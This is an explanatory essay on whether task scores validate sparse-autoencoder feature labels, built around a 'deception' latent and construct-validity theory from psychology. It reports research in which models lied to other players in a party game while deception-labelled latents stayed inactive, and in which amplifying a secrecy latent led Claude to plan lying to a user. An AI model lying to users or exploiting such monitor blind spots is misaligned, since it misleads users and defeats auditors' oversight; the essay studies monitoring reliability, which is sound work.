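# What downstream task performance can and cannot validate about interpretability features

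## Features, their labels and the scores offered as evidence

Interpretability research studies how a neural network internally turns an input into an output. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of this research looks for parts of the network that seem to stand for a recognisable concept and gives them names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "code error" or "deception". A named part is called a feature, and its name is a label. The evidence for a label is usually a score that measures how well the feature predicts whether the concept is present in a text, how much amplifying the feature changes what the model writes, or how well a written explanation of the feature predicts where it is active. Whether a good score makes the label true is a measurement problem, which psychologists faced much earlier when they had to say what their tests of intelligence or anxiety measured.

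The companies that build language models already use such features to check them for bad behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior". *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses a similar use in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic studied the model's internals during misaligned behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, looks for the mechanisms behind misaligned answers. A wrong label would do harm in such work, because an auditor who sees that a "deception" feature is inactive may conclude that the model is being honest.

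### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

A single neuron in a real network can respond to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretation would be simpler if each neuron tracked only one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this case for an image classifier, where one neuron would fire only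 for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve.

The usual explanation combines two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out before its experiments. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the concept is present to the degree that the activation vector extends in that direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions exactly at right angles, but for far more that are almost so. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a typical concept's direction has small components along many axes, so each neuron responds a little to many concepts. Templeton and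 colleagues find the theory useful in practice but acknowledge that researchers have not tested it much.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions without a list of the concepts. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form in three equations:

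$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token. The encoder, in the first line, multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds a list of constants and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step). The result *h* is a much longer list, with one entry for each unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer. These units are the latents, and for any given token most of their entries are zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the activations by scaling each latent's fixed direction (a column of the matrix *W<sub>D</sub>*) by that latent's entry in *h* and adding everything up.

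Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the loss in the third line small. The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second grows with the sum of the entries in *h*, which favours having few active latents, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity. The decoder's columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking *h* and stretching the columns, without making *h* sparser. Later designs enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest entries, but they still encode, decode and penalise the reconstruction error.

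Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

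Neither term of the loss refers to a concept, so an autoencoder can achieve a low loss with latents that match nothing a person would recognise. Templeton and colleagues say that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability. People assign meaning to a latent afterwards, by examining the inputs that activate it.

### How a latent gets its label

To label a latent, researchers typically run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder, record how strongly the latent fires on each token, and pull out the passages with the highest values. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. A person or a language model then describes in a word or a sentence what the passages share. Language models now write most labels, because there can be millions of latents, too many for people to read. Templeton and colleagues compare these automatic labels to a "variable name", the short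 name a programmer gives a piece of data to remember what it is for.

Researchers check some labels more thoroughly. They first noticed one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet because it fired on a misspelled variable in a Python program. They then found that it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. The label "typo" would have wrongly included the English misspelling and excluded division by zero, so they settled on "errors in code".

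Other labels suggest more than their passages show. The same team named a latent for "treacherous turns", a phrase that in AI safety means a system that behaves well until it is strong enough not to. The passages shown include a company that changes its conduct once an acquisition closes, platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate their market, and prosecutors who go back on their word. "Betrayal" describes these passages fairly, but a reader from AI safety might take the label to mean a good deal more.

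The top passages are also a biased sample of what activates a latent. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist sites. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. The survey treats any description of a feature as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

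### Three task scores

A task score is any measure of how well a latent, such as one labeled "deception", performs a task. Three tasks are the most common in the literature.

Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier can predict a label from a model's activations. An experimenter collects deceptive and non-deceptive passages, records the activations on each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier may use all the activations or, to test this latent, only the latent's value. If the latent-only classifier sorts 90% of new passages correctly, the latent carries information correlated with deception in that collection of texts.

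To measure steering success, the experimenter fixes the latent at several times its normal maximum, or at zero, while the model generates an answer, and then judges whether the text changes as the label predicts. Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent for secrecy. When they fixed it at five times its maximum, Claude's scratchpad, a space for working notes, contained a plan to lie to the user.

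An auto-interpretation score measures how well a written explanation of a latent predicts when the latent activates. One language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description, such as "characters who mislead others". A judge, which may be the same model, then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. The procedure does not test what the model under study does with the latent.

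Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, a suite that includes several of these measures, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. The suite's eight measures fall under four headings.

| Heading | Measure | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Trains a classifier on the few latents most relevant to a known concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Looks for unexplained gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that misses some S-words |
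| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Has a language model predict a latent's activity from its description |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and checks how well it still predicts text |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the country and not the language |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Suppresses latents tied to biology and checks that only biology answers get worse |
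| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Zeroes a few latents to rid a classifier of profession of its reliance on gender |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Zeroes the latents for one class and checks that other classifiers keep working |

SAEBench scores whole autoencoders, so a high average is weak evidence about any one latent. A reader who wants to know about a latent labelled "deception" still needs that latent's own results. SAEBench also has no test in which an evaluator amplifies a latent and rates the resulting text, so researchers have to get steering scores elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard but finds that its metrics vary in reliability. Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which did badly in the audit. At some settings, both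 scores fell as the autoencoder received more training. A newer variant of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original 5, did best.

### Predicting an outcome and measuring what the name says

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labels like the one in the running example on models that were giving false answers. It used a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models in the experiment gave a false answer at least once. The researchers then looked at public autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, where latents have automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Those latents were inactive in most of the false answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-labelled latents down or up did not stop the false answers, although the same tool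 could suppress talk of bananas. These results are preliminary, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, but they show why a label needs more evidence than a list of striking passages.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed the general problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), an article that shaped how psychologists validate tests. They imagine an employer who has applicants manipulate blocks. The employer cares about the score only because it may predict good work, and nobody needs to know what the test measures to use it that way. Once somebody says that the test measures, for example, dexterity or patience, the same correlation with good work has to support that interpretation, and other interpretations may fit it equally well.

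Five terms from this tradition recur in what follows.

A *construct* is the unobserved thing that a measurement is meant to capture. Hunger, for example, is partly indicated by hours since the last meal, but two people who both ate at noon may not be equally hungry. For a feature, the construct is the meaning attributed to it in its label.

A *criterion* is an outside outcome that researchers check a measure against. A criterion can be worse than the test it is used to check. Researchers checked early intelligence tests against schoolteachers' judgements of their pupils, but Cronbach and Meehl note that psychologists later trusted the tests over the teachers when the two disagreed.

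*Reliability* is agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing by nearly the same method. A kitchen scale that shows 540 grams three times in a row for the same bag of flour is reliable, even if the bag weighs 500. The auto-interpretation score is reliable in this sense. Chanin ran it five times on one autoencoder with different random seeds and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin also points out that an arbitrary function of the latents could be just as repeatable.

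*Convergent validity* is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same construct. If a hand on the forehead and a thermometer under the tongue identify the same children as feverish, each method gives some support to the other, because the two are unlikely to make the same errors.

*Discriminant validity* is the lack of agreement between measures that aim at different constructs. Suppose an arithmetic test consists of long written problems, and its scores correlate with pupils' reading scores as strongly as with their scores on other arithmetic tests. The test has poor discriminant validity, even if it predicts school grades well.

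An example in Cronbach and Meehl illustrates the last two, though psychologists did not yet have these names for them. A test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers rate the person, as one would expect if it measured anxiety. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which counts against ambition. The case for anxiety rests on all these correlations, including the near-zero ones, and the correlation with sweating could not have settled the question alone, however large it was.

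Features are in much the same position as test X. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ground-truth labels for a language model's internal features, so there is no final criterion to check against. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for this situation. A later section shows the full pattern of correlations as a matrix.

### Useful, real and rightly named

If the task scores all measured one underlying quality, they should rank autoencoders in about the same order. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing auto-interpretation scores with steering scores for 90 autoencoders on three models. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance. Tau was about 0.30, so the two scores ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way. The association disappeared when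 the team kept only the features that steer best. The study compared whole autoencoders, not single latents, but its results make it hard to treat either score as a substitute for the other. The scores bear on different questions, which reports of a single good score tend to conflate.

A feature's usefulness depends on the task and the alternatives; Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their own tasks. A feature can also be useful when its label is wrong. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts that invited insider trading and looked for the latents that differed most between compliance and refusal. The top latents included ones labeled "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data". Neither label concerns dishonesty, but a monitor might well be able to use these latents. The evidence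 so far consists of group averages and plots, not a tested detector.

A feature counts as real here if the model's own computation uses it, and being active is not enough. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent that a statistical search ranked first for the task hardly changes that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. The example was picked after the fact as an illustration, but the paper also proves that how a latent's activity varies with behaviour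 does not, in general, determine what an intervention on it will do.

A latent can also correlate with a task label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that looking for such correlations means running thousands of tests at once. With 16,000 latents and the usual 5% threshold, about 800 would pass even if none were related to the task.

A latent can be useful, and the model can rely on it, even if its label is wrong. A latent labelled "deception" might respond to stories about betrayal, to accusations of lying, or to the model's own false statements, and in each case it would score well on a set of test passages that mixes the three. Templeton and colleagues warn of a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The Gemma latents did not activate during the party game, which fits that warning. Their labels may describe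 the texts they were based on well enough, but still be wrong if "deception" is taken to mean something the model is doing.

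## Stating what a label claims and what would refute it

No experiment can refute the label "deception" until a researcher turns it into a claim about the model that could be false. For the same latent, that claim might be "this latent is more active on texts about lying" or "the model uses this latent to represent its own lies". Evidence that settles the first, weaker claim may hardly bear on the second, and readers can't tell from the label alone which one the researcher means.

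### Four claims that a label can make

Most readings of a label come down to one of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. *Correlation*: the latent's activity varies with the concept in some collection of texts.
2. *Encoding*: the latent carries information about the concept itself, and not only about something that tends to accompany it in those texts.
3. *Use*: the model relies on that information in normal operation.
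4. *Identity*: the latent is the model's own representation of that concept and of no other.

Researchers use "represents" for all four. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word, notes that people in machine learning commonly call a hidden layer's activity a representation of the input. In that sense, the activity only has to carry information. When a neuroscientist reports that some neurons represent a stimulus, readers often assume that other brain regions also use the information.

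Correlation is the easiest claim to establish, because it requires only labelled texts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activations under truthful and deceptive instructions and picked out the latents that differed most. Some were active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other, and the paper calls them "deception-associated features". The correlation is strong, but a latent that responded only to the instruction to lie would show the same pattern, whether or not the answer that followed was a lie.

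To show that a latent encodes a concept, an experimenter needs texts in which the concept occurs without the features that usually accompany it, and texts in which those features occur without the concept. For these latents, that means lies the model wasn't told to tell, and truthful answers it gave after being told to lie. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the available data, nobody can tell which one a latent tracks.

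A latent can also carry information that the model never uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a parallel from human vision. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. To test whether a language model uses the information, an experimenter can remove or change it while the model runs and check whether later layers and the output change as the claim predicts. The change should stay within the latent's normal range, since a much larger one shows only what happens under abnormal conditions. A null result does not rule out use. Hu and colleagues point out that later components can partly compensate when researchers switch off an attention head, which moves information between tokens.

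Errors shared by a latent and the model are better evidence that the model uses the latent than shared successes are, because the model could have reached a correct verdict by some other route. Suppose a deception latent mistakenly fires on an honest e-mail. A model that relies on the latent should treat the e-mail as dishonest, perhaps by warning the user. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the capacity for error need not be part of the definition, but the test is informative either way.

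Identity is much harder to show, and the training of a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee it. Suppose an encoder *r* and a decoder *q* rebuild the activations *x* with a certain error. For any invertible map *a*,

$$q(r(x)) = (q \circ a^{-1})\big((a \circ r)(x)\big)$$

The encoder *a* ∘ *r* and the decoder *q* ∘ *a*<sup>−1</sup> therefore have the same reconstruction error as *r* and *q*, although their latents can be mixtures of the original ones. The sparsity penalty favours some mixtures over others, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still reach similar losses. One autoencoder may have a single "deception" latent while another with an equally low training loss spreads the same information over five latents.

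A model may also have more than one direction for a concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found 800 orthogonal directions that each steered a model towards writing code. Another study found 200 independent directions for the harmlessness of a request. The survey leaves open whether the methods are at fault or whether models represent some concepts many times over. Until this is settled, finding one direction that works is poor evidence that it is the only direction for the concept.

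Joshi and colleagues explain why evidence for a weaker claim does not carry over to a stronger one. They borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. In their example, *h* is the model's internal state at some layer and *y* records whether the model refuses a harmful request:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

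$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

If the first line holds, knowing *h* helps to predict refusal. If the second holds, setting *h* to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses. The third holds if the model complied with a particular prompt *x*<sub>0</sub> but would have refused it had *h* been different. An experimenter can rerun the prompt with *h* changed, but still has to decide what else in the network to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable unless someone has controlled the relevant concepts in the data.

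In this scheme, an auto-interpretation score is evidence of association, and steering is evidence about an intervention. Joshi and colleagues accept that steering can identify a "control handle" for refusal or politeness, but they deny that this alone shows the model has an internal variable for refusal. The steering direction may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut the model does not normally take.

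### A network in place of a criterion

Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validity for tests that had no adequate criterion to check them against. For a trait such as "compulsive rigidity", the obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating, but that rating is fallible too, and so is anything used to check it.

They instead define a construct by its place in a nomological network, the system of laws in which it occurs. Some laws connect the construct to observations, some connect it to other constructs, and some connect observations to one another. The laws may be statistical, and a new construct may have only a few. But at least some must lead to predictions about observations, and the steps from construct to prediction must be explicit enough for others to check.

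Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury was interesting because it roughly agreed with touch. Later, people found that different observers read the column alike and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. Thermometer readings are now connected to so many other observations, and to theory, that nobody would correct them to match touch, which was the original criterion but is now peripheral to the network.

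A network also shows when people mean different things by the same word. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility. The same study may then convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that whoever proposes a measure must state the network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

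When a prediction fails, they allow three explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the network may contain a false law, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. The investigator may choose among them, but a revised test needs new data, and so does a revised network, because changing the network changes what the construct means. People who only want to use a published test should not use it until someone has resolved the failure.

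In the party game, most deception-labelled latents stayed inactive and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. Any of the three explanations could account for this. The deception labels may be wrong. They may also be right, if the law that puts a player's bluff and a lie to a user in the same category is false. Or the experiment may have been inadequate, since it had few trials and used an invented game history to place the model straight at the decisive moment. DeLeeuw and colleagues found the same latents inactive on selected examples of insider trading, which is some evidence against blaming the game. The next step would be to test the latents on a larger set of lies told outside games. Keeping the label and adjusting its definition until the result fits would be what Cronbach and Meehl call "rationalization", which they distinguish from construct validation.

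### A network for "deception"

A label has to be defined before it can be tested. DeLeeuw and colleagues define deception as output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and fails to acknowledge uncertainty. They deliberately assume nothing about what the model believes. Other work they cite requires the speaker to convey something it does not believe. A confidently stated mistake might count as deception under the first definition but could not under the second, so the choice of definition affects whether a deception feature should be expected to activate on honest errors.

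The table below uses "deception" in a strict sense, to mean that the model tells a user something false, although it answers the same question correctly when nothing is at stake, and that the user's believing it would serve a goal the model has in that situation. The predictions refer to lies in this sense. The last column gives a rival label that would fit the refuting result better.

| Prediction for a "deception" latent | Result that would refute it | Label that would fit better |
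|---|---|---|
| More active on the model's lies than on its correct answers to the same questions | No difference, though the latent fires on articles about fraud | "Texts about lying" |
| Active on lies in games, in sales talk and in reports on the model's own work | Active in only one of these settings | "Bluffing in games" |
| Still active on lies without words such as "secret" or "trick" | Activity disappears with the words | "Vocabulary of deceit" |
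| Inactive when a model told to lie answers truthfully | Activity follows the instruction, whatever the answer | "Told to lie" |
| Inactive on fiction, when the model writes a story in which a character lies | As active as on the model's own lies | "Characters who mislead others" |
| Inactive on sarcasm, when the model writes something false that the reader is not meant to believe | As active as on lies | "Not meant literally" |
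| Inactive on honest error, when the model gives the same false answer with nothing at stake | As active as on lies | "False statements" |
| Unrelated to subject matter, once lies and truthful answers are equally common in each subject | Activity varies mainly with the subject | "Politics" or "finance" |
| Switching it off makes lies rarer and leaves fiction and sarcasm intact | Lies are as common as before, or stories suffer just as much | "Deception", but not used here; or "pretence" |

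Fiction, sarcasm and honest error are the most important test cases for a "lying" label because each shares something with lying. Inactivity on recipes is only weak evidence for the label, since recipes have so little in common with lies. Sarcasm uses false words without aiming to be believed. An honest error is also false, but it doesn't conflict with what the model otherwise answers. If the latent is active on lies and inactive on both of these, few other labels fit.

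The predictions depend on the definition. A researcher who uses "deception" to mean anything that depicts or performs deceit would expect the latent to be active on fiction, which would support their label but refute the strict one. Both labels may be legitimate, but the researcher has to choose between them before seeing the data. The last row is also weaker evidence than it looks, since other components may compensate for the missing latent and allow lies to persist.

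"As active as" is too vague for a real study. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about neural network internals, requires researchers to fix the metric, threshold and dataset before they collect evidence. For the row on honest error, they might commit to dropping the label if the latent's activity separates 300 lies from 300 honest errors with less than 75% accuracy. The numbers are open to argument, but without such a commitment almost any result can pass as a success.

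### How much of such a network researchers have tested

The *Case Study* from the Mechanistic Validity project (May 2026) applies the project's criteria to sparse autoencoder features as a class. It assesses them from five angles, including whether the construct is coherent, the measurement is reliable and the evidence warrants the label. It rates the evidence as weak from all five. The overall verdict is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", the lowest part of the project's scale. Most latents are only "proposed", meaning that somebody has identified and labelled them, while the strongest come close to "causally suggestive". The project adds that many features may well be real, and that its verdict concerns the evidence so far.

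Its nomological network for a typical feature has six predictions:

| Prediction | How researchers test it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activates on inputs that match the label | Top-activating examples | Circular |
| Steering along the feature changes the output | Amplifying or fixing the latent | Sometimes confirmed |
| The feature's direction favours related output words | Multiplying it by the model's output matrix | Sometimes confirmed |
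| Does not activate on related inputs that do not match | Near misses such as sarcasm | Rarely tested |
| Appears again when the autoencoder starts from another random seed | Comparing the two sets of latents | Partly confirmed |
| Has one role, and is not a blend of things that occur together | Looking for unrelated activating inputs | Open |

Top-activating examples are circular evidence for a label because the label came from them. If someone reads the twenty passages that activate a latent most strongly, labels it "deception", and then cites the same passages to prove that it responds to deception, the label had almost no chance of failing. This falls short of what the philosopher Karl Popper called corroboration, which requires surviving a test that might have gone the other way. Passages that played no part in the labelling are a better test, though they may also contain whatever else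 accompanied the concept in the original twenty.

The project doubts abstract labels in particular, for the reason given in the row on related non-matches. A "deception" feature might equally be one for formal language with negation, or for long sentences. Examples that all contain deception cannot rule out these alternatives.

These ratings are the project's own judgement, and the project gives no count of the studies behind phrases such as "rarely tested". Some features have better evidence than the typical case it describes. For example, the "errors in code" latent passed a near-miss test on misspelled English. But one careful check on one latent is little evidence about the millions of others that have only an automatic label.

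Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at a related gap in the published papers. A causal claim is identified when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, rules out the other answers. For sparse autoencoders they list four assumptions behind claims about single features:

- The autoencoder recovers the directions that the model itself uses, and not an arbitrary rotation of them.
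- Its features do not break down into simpler ones.
- Each feature corresponds to one coherent concept.
- Together, the features include everything that matters causally.

A steering result shows that a feature can affect the output, but it doesn't test the first two assumptions. Lin and Liu make this point by distinguishing validation from identification.

They first coded ten well-known papers on methods including circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and the other four did not state them. None included a test that could have falsified its causal claim, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so in part.

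In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section in any of them. Depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation metric instead of an identification argument, including all six on sparse autoencoders.

The result of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions would rarely be visible. The ten-paper audit did search the main texts, but it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. Agreement in the larger audit was also modest. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions and 0.43 for the substitution of metrics. It is also debatable whether *Scaling Monosemanticity* should be coded as making no explicit statement. The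 paper sets out the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, but does not state the further assumption that its autoencoders recover the model's own directions.

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap in the wording of claims. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and compared what each method could establish with what verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" ordinarily mean. About half the claims allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They call this a potential gap, since some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field. Neither study measures how often interpretability claims are false, but both suggest that readers usually have to work out the claim and its assumptions themselves.

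Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, how they identify it. The main text would list the assumptions, give a test or a possible refuting result for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Authors who do not want to defend a causal claim could describe an association instead.

### Whether there is enough theory to build on

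The main objection to this approach is that a nomological network needs a theory, and nobody has a theory of a language model's concepts. Psychologists know a good deal about when people lie, but nobody knows whether a model's lies, fiction and sarcasm should involve separate internal states. The prediction that a "deception" latent stays inactive on fiction is based on what the word means to people, and a model might represent these things differently. We would then learn little about the latent from a failed prediction, because the nomological network was itself a guess.

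The objection has some support from psychology. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that researchers cite Cronbach and Meehl widely but seldom build the networks they recommended. He quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's view that in most areas of research "the required theory is lacking". Borsboom (2006) observes that serious measurement models are rare throughout psychology. Schimmack is more hopeful than Kane and points to industrial psychology, where researchers estimated validity with only rudimentary causal theories. They estimated that less than half the variance in scores reflected the construct.

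Two rival accounts of validity are meant to work without the network. One is the causal account in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations with other measures are at most evidence that these conditions hold. The account suits some features well, such as one labelled as detecting mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, because such mentions plainly exist in text and an experimenter can insert or delete one and see how the latent's activation changes. The account is harder to apply to "deception" as a state of the model, because whether the model has any such state is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

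The inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Kane refined, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores, not of the test itself. An auditor using it would ask whether the evidence justifies inferring "this answer is probably honest" from "the latent is inactive", without asking whether a deception state exists. This suits practical monitoring, but it does little to define "deception", and without a definition the auditor cannot tell which cases to test. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

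Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks as the way to validate tests of language models' abilities. Freiesleben argues that under the causal account, researchers must prove that a model has something like reasoning as an internal attribute, and interpretability research has so far isolated mainly narrow mechanisms, such as those for particular places or for addition. With a network, researchers can skip that proof. They can start from the best theory of human abilities, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence, and check whether models' scores follow the same pattern. If the scores don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first and revise the theory later. Such patterns are easier to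 check in models than in people, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests.

The reply only partly applies to features. Testing is just as easy, since an experimenter can run a latent on thousands of lies, stories and honest errors in an afternoon. But the starting theory is much weaker. Freiesleben can draw on a model of human abilities backed by decades of data, and there is no comparable account of how deceit, pretence and error relate inside a network. Borrowing from human psychology also carries a risk that Joshi and colleagues stress, that people will project their own concepts onto a system organised differently.

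At least one interpretability construct, the induction head, has a respectable network of connections. An induction head is an attention head that looks back to the previous occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever came after it. Mechanistic Validity links it to a characteristic attention pattern, a partner head in an earlier layer, better predictions on repeated sequences and a sudden change in the loss during training. Researchers can test each separately. However, the term's consequences are far easier to derive than those of an everyday word such as "deception", because it names a computation.

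Cronbach and Meehl did not expect a finished theory either. One of their examples is a personality scale built from patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among professional actors, high school dropouts and hunters who had carelessly shot someone. No simple description of behaviour covers all these groups, yet clinicians familiar with the scale could readily have guessed each result from a rough idea of the trait. A "deception" label could meet about the same standard now, with a sketchy network that still makes varied predictions, some of which may fail. The lack of theory most damages claims of identity, which depend on how the model divides up its concepts. To test the weaker claim that a latent tracks lies and not sarcasm, a researcher needs little more than agreement among people about which texts are which.

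## Judging what probing accuracy shows

Probing accuracy can support the two weakest claims about a labelled feature, that it correlates with the concept and that it encodes the concept. Even for these claims, a high score needs checking, because a probe, the classifier that reads the activations, can score well by detecting something that accompanies the concept or by memorising its training examples. Showing that the model uses the feature is a stronger claim and requires intervening on the model.

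### How researchers fit and score a probe

To fit a linear probe for deception, a researcher records the activations *x* for each deceptive or honest passage at one layer, often at the last token, since the model has read the whole passage by then. The probe gives each passage a probability of being deceptive:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *x*, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels on the training passages as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher chooses the strength of that penalty using a second group of passages and reports the score on a third group, used for neither step. The weights form a direction in the space of activations, so a linear probe also yields a candidate feature.

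A single-latent probe reads one entry of *h*, the sparse autoencoder's list of latent activities, in place of *x*. To choose the entry, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compare the average activity of each latent *i* on the two groups of training passages and keep the latent with the largest gap:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \left| \bar{h}_i^{\,\text{deceptive}} - \bar{h}_i^{\,\text{honest}} \right|$$

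Logistic regression on that one number just means choosing a cut-off. A *k*-sparse probe uses the top *k* latents instead of one. Choosing the best latent out of thousands has its own risk of contamination, but a researcher testing a latent already labeled "deception" can skip the search and fit only the cut-off.

Accuracy, the share of passages the probe gets right, depends on how common each group is. If 5% of passages are deceptive, a probe that always answers "honest" is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive passage a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a probe that guesses or always answers "honest".

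### Correlated concepts and bad labels

A high score on new passages shows that the activations contain information separating the two groups, and that a simple classifier can read it. But the groups may differ in more than the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent picked out headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.782, though its automatically generated description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations".

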